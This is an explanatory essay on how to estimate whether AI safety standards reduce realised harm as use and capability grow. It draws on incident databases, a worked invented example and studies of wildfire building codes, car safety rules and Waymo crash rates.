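# Measuring whether AI safety standards reduce realised harm while the hazard grows

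## Why counts of AI harm cannot show whether a safety standard works

An AI safety standard is any requirement meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It may be a law, a technical norm, a compulsory test, a deployment rule, or a policy that a developer has committed to follow. Judging a standard means finding out how much harm it has prevented, which is difficult while AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used. Harm can rise even when a standard works well, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to any standard.

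The most familiar figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020 that collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), put the 2024 figure 56.4% above the 2023 figure, which implies 149 incidents in 2023. The annual count had stayed under 100 until 2022.

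The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to pick out AI stories from the world's news. AIM held about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 at the start of December.

Failing standards would produce rising counts like these, but so would a standard that halved the danger of each use while the number of uses grew fourfold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, so the mere existence of incidents is not evidence against the safeguards.

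Falling counts are also hard to interpret. TIME found in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination had dropped in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Rules against discrimination may have begun to work, or journalists may have shifted their attention to deepfakes.

### How harm gets into the record

Both records draw largely on news reports. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI considers the resulting entries better in quality, but notes that the database grows slowly and leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. The OECD's software searches more widely, but *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes its entries as probably only a subset of all AI incidents and hazards worldwide.

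Incident counts also depend on what the editors search for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by the database's editor, warned readers not to treat clusters among them as a measure of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had found manipulated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. Another entry, an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland, dates from June 2021. The database had added 109 incidents in the previous three months, many of them from searches of non-English media for cases it had missed, according to Atherton's May 2026 roundup. The totals alone show a 36% rise from one quarter to the next, but not how much the editors' searches contributed to it.

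The OECD's total includes warnings as well as incidents. Its entries for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could wipe out asset values, a credit-rating agency's stress test that led to no downgrades, and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. None of these had hurt anyone. On the same page, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share usefully corrects for how much journalists write about AI, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. Coverage also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and finds that some make up a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking share.

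Researchers also do not agree on what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single entry in the AI Incident Database can represent one instance of a harm or hundreds.

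Delay also distorts incident counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured an average lag of 170 days for 75 driverless-car incidents in the database, so the most recent months always appear to have fewer incidents than they will later. They conclude more broadly that incident databases cannot measure risk without knowing how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents anyone reports.

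### The quantities inside a count

Researchers who study natural disasters have long distinguished a danger from the damage it does, and their terms also suit AI harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, describes disaster risk as the result of a hazard meeting people and places that are both exposed and vulnerable. For example, a river in flood is a hazard, the houses on the flood plain are the exposure, and their mud-brick walls are a vulnerability.

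For AI, the hazard is the potential to cause harm, which grows with what systems can do and what people try to do with them. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or devices in use. Vulnerability is how likely a given hazard is to hurt the exposed people or systems, and how badly. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* instead uses "AI hazard" to mean an event that is only potentially harmful, and "AI incident" to mean one that leads to actual harm.

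Realised harm is harm that has happened, as opposed to harm that was possible or that someone predicted. Three more quantities connect it to the record:

- the harm rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by exposure
- severity, which is how bad an event is, in deaths, injuries, money or points on a defined scale
- the reporting rate, which is the share of harmful events that enters the record in use

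Multiplying them gives an identity:

recorded harm = exposure × harm rate × mean severity × reporting rate

The number of harmful events is exposure times the harm rate. Realised harm is that number times mean severity, and recorded harm is realised harm times the reporting rate. Hazard and vulnerability are not separate terms because they act through the harm rate and severity. For instance, a more convincing voice clone raises the share of scam calls that end in a payment, and may raise the size of the payment. The harm rate falls when people hang up and ring the real relative.

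The identity is exact only if reporting does not depend on severity. In practice it does, because newspapers cover deaths more readily than nuisances. Weighting each event by its severity when calculating the reporting rate corrects for this. A plain count of incidents, such as the 362 for 2025, leaves out severity.

Since the four terms multiply, a change in one scales the effect of all the others, and it is awkward to say how much each contributed. Logarithms solve this by turning the product into a sum:

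change in ln(recorded harm) = change in ln(exposure) + change in ln(harm rate) + change in ln(mean severity) + change in ln(reporting rate)

The harm-rate term splits in the same way into one part due to capability, one due to the standard and one due to everyone's own precautions.

The AI Incident Database's yearly count grew by a factor of 2.4 from 2023 to 2025, but the rate of harm could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. If AI use doubled and the reporting rate rose by a fifth, the harm rate did not change. If use tripled and the reporting rate stayed the same, the harm rate fell by 19%. If neither use nor reporting changed, the harm rate more than doubled. Determining which of these happened would require exposure data, which for most kinds of AI harm either do not exist or are not public.

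### An invented example

Suppose people use an AI system a million times in year 1. Ten of those uses end in harm, each with a severity of 1, so realised harm is 10.

In year 2, use of the system quadruples. The system is also more capable, which multiplies the harm rate by 1.5 and the severity of each event by 2. A new safety standard cuts the harm rate by 40%. Defenders, the people and organisations that might be targeted, cut it by another 20% through precautions they would have taken without the standard. The reporting rate rises from 20% to 40%.

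The harm rate in year 2 is therefore 10 × 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 7.2 events per million uses. Without the standard, the factor of 0.6 drops out and the rate is 12.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 with the standard | Year 2 without the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 10 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Harmful events | 10 | 28.8 | 48 |
| Mean severity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
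| Realised harm | 10 | 57.6 | 96 |

The standard's effect is the difference between the last two columns. It brought realised harm down from 96 to 57.6, a cut of 40%.

Almost every other comparison is misleading. An honest analyst could publish any of the following figures, but none of them measures the standard's effect. Realised harm rose almost sixfold, from 10 to 57.6. Recorded harm rose more than elevenfold, from 2 to about 23, because the share of events recorded also doubled. Events per use fell by 28%, but harm per use, which accounts for severity, rose by 44%.

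In logarithms, the changes add up as follows:

| Source of change | Multiplier | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in use | 4 | +1.39 |
| Capability, through the harm rate | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| Capability, through severity | 2 | +0.69 |
| The standard | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| Defenders' precautions | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Reporting | 2 | +0.69 |
| Recorded harm | 11.52 | +2.44 |

The standard lowers the count by a considerable amount, but growth in use alone has nearly three times as large an effect in the opposite direction. Increased reporting also outweighs the standard's effect, even if the amount of harm stays the same. The standard may itself cause that increase, because a law that requires firms to disclose incidents raises the recorded total on the day it takes effect.

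A subtler mistake is to credit the standard with the effect of the defenders' precautions as well as its own. With only capability and growth changing, 4 million uses at 15 events per million and a severity of 2 would have produced harm of 120. The actual figure, 57.6, is 52% lower. Attributing that whole reduction to the standard overstates its effect, because the precautions contributed to it and the defenders would have taken them without the standard.

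### The missing column

The right-hand column of the first table is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened over the same period without the standard. We can fill it in only because the numbers are imaginary. Nobody can observe the same year both with and without a standard, so for a real one, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual from other evidence.

A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier period as the estimate of the missing column. In the example, year 1 also had no standard, but it differs from the missing column in exposure, capability and precautions, so the rise from 10 to 57.6 does not show that the standard failed. Laws also tend to be announced before they start. If firms change their products in the meantime, the "before" period already contains part of the law's effect.

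Dividing by exposure removes one of these differences and is worth doing. McGregor (2026) points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that driverless cars are spreading while getting safer per mile, which a total count of crashes would hide. But a harm rate still does not show what would have happened without the standard. In their classification of incident trends, Mengesha and colleagues describe falling harm per use amid growing use as "suggesting existing safeguards are working". That may be a reasonable first guess about safeguards in general, but it is weak evidence that a particular standard works. If the invented example had no standard, and defenders halved the harm rate while capability still multiplied it by 1.5, the rate would fall by 25%, from 10 to 7.5. If instead the standard stayed in place and capability multiplied the rate by 2.5 rather than 1.5, the rate would rise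 from 10 to 12, even though the standard would still prevent 40% of the harm.

A comparison group gives a better estimate of the standard's effect. In a hypothetical neighbouring country with the same systems, the same growth in capability and equally careful citizens, but no standard, the harm rate goes from 10 to 12, a factor of 1.2. The regulated country's rate goes from 10 to 7.2, a factor of 0.72. Dividing 0.72 by 1.2 gives 0.6, which recovers the 40% cut. This assumes that the two countries' harm rates would have changed by the same factor without the standard. However, a developer that alters its model to satisfy one country's law may well ship the altered model everywhere. The neighbour would then get some of the benefit, and the comparison would understate the standard's effect.

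Random assignment is the most dependable source of a counterfactual because it makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the thing under study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Those trials estimate the effect of access to AI, so measuring the effect of a standard would require randomising the standard itself. A parliament can hardly do that with a national law, but a developer can do it with a single safeguard by switching it on for a random half of its users, unless the harm is so grave that withholding the safeguard would be indefensible.

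### Four kinds of adaptation

The careful defenders in the example are a simple case of adaptation. Adaptation is any change in behaviour by victims, defenders, users, attackers or regulated firms in response to the hazard or the standard. Some adaptation reduces harm, and some offsets the effect of a standard.

Potential victims protect themselves, as when a family agrees on a password after hearing about cloned voices, or a bank holds large transfers for a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses such measures at the scale of whole countries as societal resilience, the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI harms. For a real standard, there is usually no trustworthy figure to replace the example's 20%.

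Attackers may get past a safeguard, which is evasion, or shift to a place, product or method that it does not cover, which is displacement. An OECD entry from September 2026 describes evasion in Brazil, where criminals used AI face-comparison tools to find lookalikes who could pass biometric identity checks. Displacement is harder to spot, because the record for the regulated product improves. Also in September, according to the OECD, the AI developer Anthropic reported that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for weapons development. A count of blocked attempts at one developer cannot show whether those people gave up or turned to another company's model.

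Users may take more risk because they feel better protected, a response known as risk compensation. A lawyer who hears that a research tool has passed an accuracy test might stop checking its citations. The tool would then make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would end up in court. The AI Incident Database's batch for May to July 2026 contains 19 entries on fabricated citations, newsroom failures and similar errors in formal records. These entries show that people file unchecked AI output. To establish risk compensation, researchers would need to know whether those people had checked more carefully before someone vouched for the tool.

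Regulated firms also have a reason to optimise for the test. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Writing on AI now cites that paper, including *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts on which developers score their models. If a standard demands a certain score, a developer can reach it by making the model safer in general or only on prompts that resemble the benchmark, and the second route often takes less work. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use on one such benchmark, AILuminate, but every model did worse when testers tried to trick it. That gap can arise without any training to the test, but it does mean that a good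 score under ordinary use is weak evidence of how a system will behave under attack.

### When to adjust for adaptation

The reason people adapted determines whether it is right to treat their adaptation as noise and adjust for it statistically, for instance by comparing only places where people take similar precautions.

In the invented example, the defenders would have taken their precautions even without the standard. If a study compares a country that has the standard with one where people are less careful, the difference in precautions is a confounder, because it affects harm but the standard did not cause it. An analyst should adjust for it, which gives an answer of 40%.

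If the standard had required developers to warn the public about scams, and those warnings were why people became careful, every number for year 2 would stay the same. But without the standard, people would have taken no precautions and realised harm would have been 120, so the standard's effect would be 52%. The precautions would then be a mediator, a step on the path from the standard to the outcome. Adjusting for them would again give 40%, which would now be too low. That is only the effect the standard would have had if nobody had changed their behaviour because of it.

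Many real cases will fall in between. If defenders would have cut the harm rate by 10% on their own and the standard led them to cut it by 20% instead, harm without the standard would have been 108, and the standard's effect is about 47%.

The same reasoning applies to adaptation that causes harm. In the original example, the standard prevents 38.4 units of harm. If half of that harm reappears on a product the standard does not cover, total harm is 76.8 rather than 57.6, and the effect is 20%. An evaluation that holds attackers' use of other products constant, or ignores those products, will still report 40%. Displacement and risk compensation are both consequences of the standard, so an estimate of its effect should include them.

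Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce what statisticians call collider bias. Imagine that towns take precautions either because the standard prompts them or because scammers have hit them hard, and that an analyst compares only towns with strong precautions. The towns without the standard must have been hit hard, whereas many of the towns with it are ordinary places that followed the advice. The towns without the standard will show more harm partly because they were in more danger to begin with, but the analyst will credit the standard with the difference.

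The year's figures are the same whether the true effect is 40% or 52%, so more data of the same kind will not show which is correct. Evaluators also need an account of who changed their behaviour and why. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes writing that account in advance, covering the pathways by which each harm arises, the points at which a measure acts on them, and the evidence that would separate rival explanations. Timing helps a little, because the standard probably did not cause precautions that were already spreading at the same pace before anyone proposed it.

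Exposure can also be a mediator, because a standard can reduce harm by reducing exposure. For example, a rule that keeps children off companion chatbots may prevent a lot of harm by reducing the number of conversations children have with them. If the harm per conversation stayed the same, an evaluator who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the rule had done nothing.

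## Two older standards: wildfire building codes and car safety rules

Researchers have estimated how much harm would have occurred without certain safety standards that are much older than any AI law. California's wildfire building codes and US car safety rules are useful cases because wildfire losses were growing in California while the codes took effect, and Americans were driving more almost every year. The wildfire evidence is fairly clean, but the evidence on cars took decades to settle, mainly because researchers disagreed about whether drivers of safer cars take more risks.

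### California's wildfire codes

In 1991 a fire in the hills of Oakland killed 25 people and caused $1.5 billion of damage. California responded with a series of building laws for fire-prone areas. From 1995 new homes there had to have fire-resistant roofs. In 1997 the state raised the required grade in high-hazard areas to Class A, a rating for roofs that withstand a burning brand in high wind for 90 minutes. In 2008 it extended the rules to the rest of the house. Siding and eaves had to resist fire, vents needed fine mesh to keep out embers, windows had to withstand fire for at least 20 minutes, and decks had to be non-combustible.

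In *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, Baylis and Boomhower (2026) measured the effects of these codes using data on US homes that wildfires have reached since 2000. The figures here come from their 2021 working paper of the same title.

A count of losses would have made the codes look useless. The California fires in the data destroyed 16 single-family homes in 2013 and about 9,750 in 2018, mostly in the Camp Fire.

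Baylis and Boomhower collected damage records from state agencies and county tax assessors and matched them to property records for every single-family home inside the burned areas. Their data cover 55,408 homes and 112 fires between 2003 and 2020, in California, Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington. The fires destroyed 39% of the homes. The data also include the 61% that survived, which are needed to calculate the rate of destruction. A list of only destroyed homes might contain many old ones simply because most homes are old. Coverage is less complete outside California, where 11 of the 15 hardest-hit counties supplied records.

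### Removing the growth of the hazard

Wildfires vary widely in severity. The Camp Fire destroyed 80% of the single-family homes inside its perimeter, while the Woolsey Fire, in the same year, destroyed 10%. If newer homes happened to face mostly milder fires, they would seem more fire-resistant than they are.

Baylis and Boomhower therefore compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire. Their regression includes a fixed effect, or separate baseline, for each street in each fire, so only differences between homes on that street affect the result. These homes face almost the same wind, dry vegetation and delay before fire engines arrive. Fires may have grown worse between 2003 and 2020, but that cannot distort the result, because the method never compares a house in a 2020 fire with one in a 2003 fire. In the terms of disaster research, comparing homes within the same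 fire perimeter holds exposure constant, and comparing homes on the same street holds the hazard constant. The remaining difference is in vulnerability, which building codes are supposed to change.

Where the code was compulsory, homes built before about 1993 had the same risk of burning down regardless of their year of construction. The risk then fell quickly for homes built in the second half of the 1990s, when the roofing rules came in, and probably fell again for those built after 2008. A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points, or 40%, less likely to burn down than a 1990 home in the same fire. This timing is evidence that the code reduced the risk, because gradual progress in construction would have lowered it steadily across the decades.

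### Difference-in-differences

Still, a newer home might survive for reasons unrelated to the code. Its timber and seals are newer, for example, and its owner may have read the same fire-safety leaflets as everyone else. Newer homes in places without a code also have these advantages, so researchers can measure the size of the advantages there.

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to use that information. It subtracts the change among those outside a rule from the change among those subject to it, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. For the wildfire codes, the group subject to the rule is homes on California land where the state provides fire protection and sets the building rules directly. The comparison group is homes in areas without local codes in the other four states, and in parts of California that the state never recommended for its strictest hazard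 zones. The table gives the chance of destruction in percentage points, relative to an older home outside the code.

| | Built before 1998 | Built 2008–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compulsory | −2.2 | −15.9 | −13.7 |
| No code | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −13.1 |

The codes therefore account for about 13 of the 16 percentage points. Older homes had around a 40% chance of burning down in one of these fires, so a reduction of 13.1 points lowers that risk by about a third.

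The earlier comparison of two imaginary countries used the same logic but divided one change by the other instead of subtracting. The two methods can give very different results when the groups start from very different levels. Here the groups start about 2 points apart, and both methods give a cut of roughly 35% from the level code-area homes would otherwise have had.

Either way, the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can check this directly, but the flat stretch before 1993 makes it more plausible, because homes in the code areas were not already improving when the rules took effect.

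### What people did without a mandate

In places without a code, national programmes such as Firewise USA still gave residents advice and incentives to protect their homes. The 13.1 points therefore measure how much a compulsory code added to the effect of advice and private caution, which is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to make a measure compulsory.

Baylis and Boomhower also estimated how many owners protect their homes without being required to. State inspectors had recorded the features of California homes built before 1990, when no code applied. Among those with usable records, 29% had fire-resistant eaves and 54% had fire-resistant windows, and the shares for siding and vents fell in between. The economists used a third as a cautious overall figure. If a third of homes would have met the code anyway, the code changed only the other two-thirds, and its effect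 on each of those was 13.1 ÷ 0.67, or about 19.5 points.

Fire-resistant construction cuts the risk by about 19.5 percentage points, but the law that requires it cuts the average risk by 13.1. A laboratory test of the materials can at best show the larger reduction. The difference between the two figures depends on the one-third estimate, which is shaky because more than half of the inspection records lacked the necessary detail.

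### Neighbours, and the limits of the study

The codes also protected homes that did not meet them, because burning houses set fire to other houses. Having one pre-code house within 10 metres raised a home's chance of destruction by 2 percentage points, and having two or more raised it by about 3. Nearby houses that met the code added no measurable risk. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that replacing a pre-code house next door with one built to code lowers a home's risk by around 2 points, or 6%.

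The effect disappeared at 30 to 40 metres, about the distance within which fire managers expect one structure to ignite another. Old houses 60 metres away did not predict damage, which suggests that old houses nearby were not merely a sign of a riskier part of the street.

Through spillovers of this kind, an old home beside a new one gets some of the code's benefit, so the main comparison between old and new homes understates the code's effect. The distortion was tiny in this case, as adjusting for close neighbours moved the estimate for the newest California homes only from 12.9 to 12.8 points.

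The comparison group is a more serious weakness because it contains only about 280 homes built from 2008 to 2016. The small change of −0.6 points outside the code therefore has a margin of error of more than 6 points. For homes built from 1998 to 2007, the same subtraction gives a code effect of only 5.2 points, because homes outside the code seem to have improved by 3.8 points in those years. That improvement may be chance, but it makes the evidence for the roofing rules alone weaker than the evidence for the full set of rules in force since 2008. The comparison may also understate the code's effect, because some owners of old homes have since installed compliant roofs, which makes those homes look sturdier than they originally were.

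The study also measures only whether homes survive once a fire has arrived. Because it compares homes within burned areas, it could not detect an increase in the number of homes exposed to fire if the codes made people feel safe enough to build in more dangerous places. Whether the codes are worth their cost depends on the fire risk as well as the 13-point effect. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that compliance adds $15,660 to the cost of a new home and pays for itself where the yearly chance of a damaging fire is above roughly 0.4%. Refitting an existing home costs about four times as much, which they find worthwhile only in areas of extreme hazard.

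### Car safety and growth in driving

The United States has had federal safety standards for new cars since 1968. The early rules covered seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

The main complication with cars is exposure, or how much people drive. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers 1983 to 1997, when about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people, such as pedestrians and cyclists, died on American roads each year. Neither annual count shows a clear trend, but both fall when divided by the miles Americans drove.

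Deaths per mile is a harm rate, so it adjusts for growth in driving, but it does not isolate the effect of the standards. The rate fell for pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect, as well as for people in cars, so other causes must have contributed. Better roads, better emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving are obvious candidates. The rate also depends on who is driving. When the large generation born after the Second World War passed the age of 25, teenagers drove a smaller share of the miles, which would have lowered the death rate even if no car had changed.

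### How the road safety agency counts lives saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, estimates lives saved device by device rather than from the overall death rate. Kahane explains the procedure in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. Analysts first compare crash records for cars of the same model built just before and just after a device was added. This gives the device's effectiveness, as a percentage reduction in deaths. Kahane's example starts with 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology.

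| Change to the cars | Reduction in deaths | Deaths remaining | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point belt, worn by every driver | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

For real years, analysts run the calculation backwards. NHTSA's register of fatal crashes goes back to 1975 and includes each car's model year, so they know what equipment it had. They start with the 381 recorded deaths and remove the effect of each device in turn, newest first, which raises the total to 510, then 879, then 1,000. The difference between 1,000 and 381 is the number of lives saved, 619. Removing the devices in another order would change how many of those lives are credited to each device, but not the total.

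Kahane's estimates account for the spread of each device through the fleet, because every recorded death involves a car with known equipment. The share of potential occupant deaths that the devices prevented rose from 0.4% in 1960 to 56% in 2012. Occupant deaths fell from 28,183 to 21,696 over that period, whereas Kahane estimates that they would have risen to 49,214 with 1960 technology and no belts. The devices saved an estimated 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

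Installing seat belts did not guarantee that people wore them. From 1978 to 1983, belt use declined and the number of lives saved stayed near 4,000 a year. That number more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, as states began to require people to wear belts. Much of the benefit of a federal equipment rule thus depended on state seat belt laws.

### How much credit the standards deserve

Some manufacturers fitted safety devices before any rule required them. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, separated this voluntary installation from the effect of the standards. They took the share of new cars that had a device in the last model year before NHTSA proposed a rule, and assumed that this share would never have changed without the rule. If 30% of cars had the device before the proposal and 100% had it two years later, they attributed 30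 percentage points to manufacturers and 70 to the standard. They used the date of the proposal rather than the final rule so that early compliance would not count as voluntary.

On this basis the standards account for 63% of the net benefits, but that figure depends on the frozen baseline being right. If customer demand would have put the device in 60% of cars without a rule, the standard should be credited with 40 percentage points rather than 70. The wildfire study could observe what happened in places without a code, but a national car standard applies everywhere, so Simons and colleagues had to assume what would have happened without one.

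Publicity often doesn't separate the effect of the standards from that of voluntary installation. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The same announcement puts the benefits at $17.3 trillion. Simons and colleagues attribute $6.4 trillion of that to voluntary installation, so the 860,000 very probably includes people who would have been saved without the standards.

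The method also assumes that drivers behave the same way with or without the devices. Suppose belts cut deaths per crash by 42% but made drivers careless enough to have 10% more crashes. If 1,000 people would have died without belts, 638 would die with them. An analyst working backwards from 638 would estimate 1,100 deaths without belts and report 462 lives saved, when the true number is 362. Any extra pedestrian deaths would reduce the true number further.

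### Peltzman's objection

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that this behavioural response was large enough to cancel the benefit. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

He argues that drivers choose how much risk to take. Driving fast saves time but raises the chance of a crash. A seat belt or padded dashboard makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so drivers have less reason to be careful, and they go faster or pay less attention. Each crash then kills fewer occupants, but there are more crashes, and pedestrians face more danger with no extra protection. The theory does not predict how much drivers will respond, so total deaths could fall by less than engineers expect, stay the same or rise.

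To find out, Peltzman needed to know what the death rate would have been without the regulations. In the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking his research assistant to estimate it. The actual rate was no lower than the estimate. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that driver deaths had fallen, while accidents and pedestrian injuries had risen above the expected level, which also fitted his theory. Peltzman was more cautious about driver behaviour in his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

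Peltzman was right to count any deaths that the rules caused, but his estimate of the death rate without the rules was weak. He projected it from past trends and had no unregulated group to check it against. If the projection was too low, effective rules would look useless. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations, when reconstructed, were too unstable to use for prediction. It also argues that he chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors.

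### What later studies found

Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, compared cars built before and after the federal rules instead of comparing years. He used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, when both groups were on the roads. After adjusting for the type and age of vehicle, he found substantially fewer occupant deaths per 100 million miles in the regulated cars. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. These results depend heavily on the adjustment for age, because the regulated cars were also newer.

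State seat belt laws later provided a better test. New York adopted the first in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. Because the dates varied, Cohen and Einav could use difference-in-differences, comparing changes in states that had just passed a law with changes elsewhere. They also had data on how many people wore belts.

Earlier researchers had drawn the wrong conclusions from those data. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives and nobody drives worse. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if they needed another reason to stop the car. Deaths among occupants fell as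 a result. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts can affect only by changing how people drive, did not change significantly.

The belts nevertheless saved fewer people than the government expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, against an official estimate of 5,536. Risk compensation does not seem to explain the shortfall. Part of the reason may be that cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and they may have fewer serious crashes anyway. Multiplying the belts' effectiveness by their use gave an estimate about two to four times as large as the one based on deaths after real belt laws.

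*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. It also corrected for a flaw in standard difference-in-differences. When states adopt a law at different times, early adopters serve as a comparison group for later ones, which can distort the result if the law's effect grows over time. With and without the correction, laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The death rate was flat before these laws took effect and dropped afterwards. The weaker laws had smaller effects that varied with the statistical model.

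Their main models again show no effect on people outside the car. A few alternative versions show an increase in deaths, mostly those that give larger states more weight, so some risk compensation remains possible. With 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 others a year, a 5% fall in occupant deaths saves 1,750 people, and other deaths would have to rise by 35% to cancel that benefit. The occupant figure already includes any harm that careless belt-wearers do to themselves and their passengers. Belt laws differ from the equipment rules of the 1960s, but Robertson's results and the belt studies together leave little support for Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled out the whole gain.

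### What made the measurements possible

Tax records give each house's year of construction, and each car has a model year, so researchers could tell which ones were subject to a rule that took effect in a given year. Old houses and cars also stay in use for decades beside new ones, facing the same fires and traffic. But an AI developer can replace a model for all its users overnight, and once the old version is gone, nobody can observe how it would have performed in the new conditions.

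Researchers could also make comparisons with places the rules didn't cover, such as Oregon's fire zones or the states that were slow to pass seat belt laws. AI products are usually the same in places with and without a given rule.

Officials record destroyed houses and road deaths whether or not a safety standard exists, so the reporting rate was high and did not jump when the rules changed. There is no comparable register of people misled by chatbots or defrauded with cloned voices.

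Finally, fire perimeters and vehicle mileage gave a public measure of exposure, which most kinds of AI harm lack. Driverless cars are an exception because outsiders can count their miles and crashes.

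## Driverless cars: crash rates and what they say about the rules

Waymo, a Google-owned company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It publishes the number of miles they drive, and federal rules require it to report their crashes, so outsiders can calculate a harm rate. The rate is lower than that of human drivers, but it does not show how much any safety rule has reduced harm. That would require knowing how the same cars would have performed without the rule.

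Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The count rose because the cars drove much further. The same article puts Waymo's crashes per million miles at about 57 in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. This tenfold fall is misleading, because NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025.

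### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage differences and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts in this table are calculated from those figures.

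| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. In percentage terms, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is largest for single-vehicle crashes, with 2 against an expected 72, and almost as large at intersections, with 15 against an expected 404. It is smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

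Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because two human drivers who collide have each had a crash, and counting the collision once would make human drivers look safer than they are. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

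For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo does not make this correction to the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

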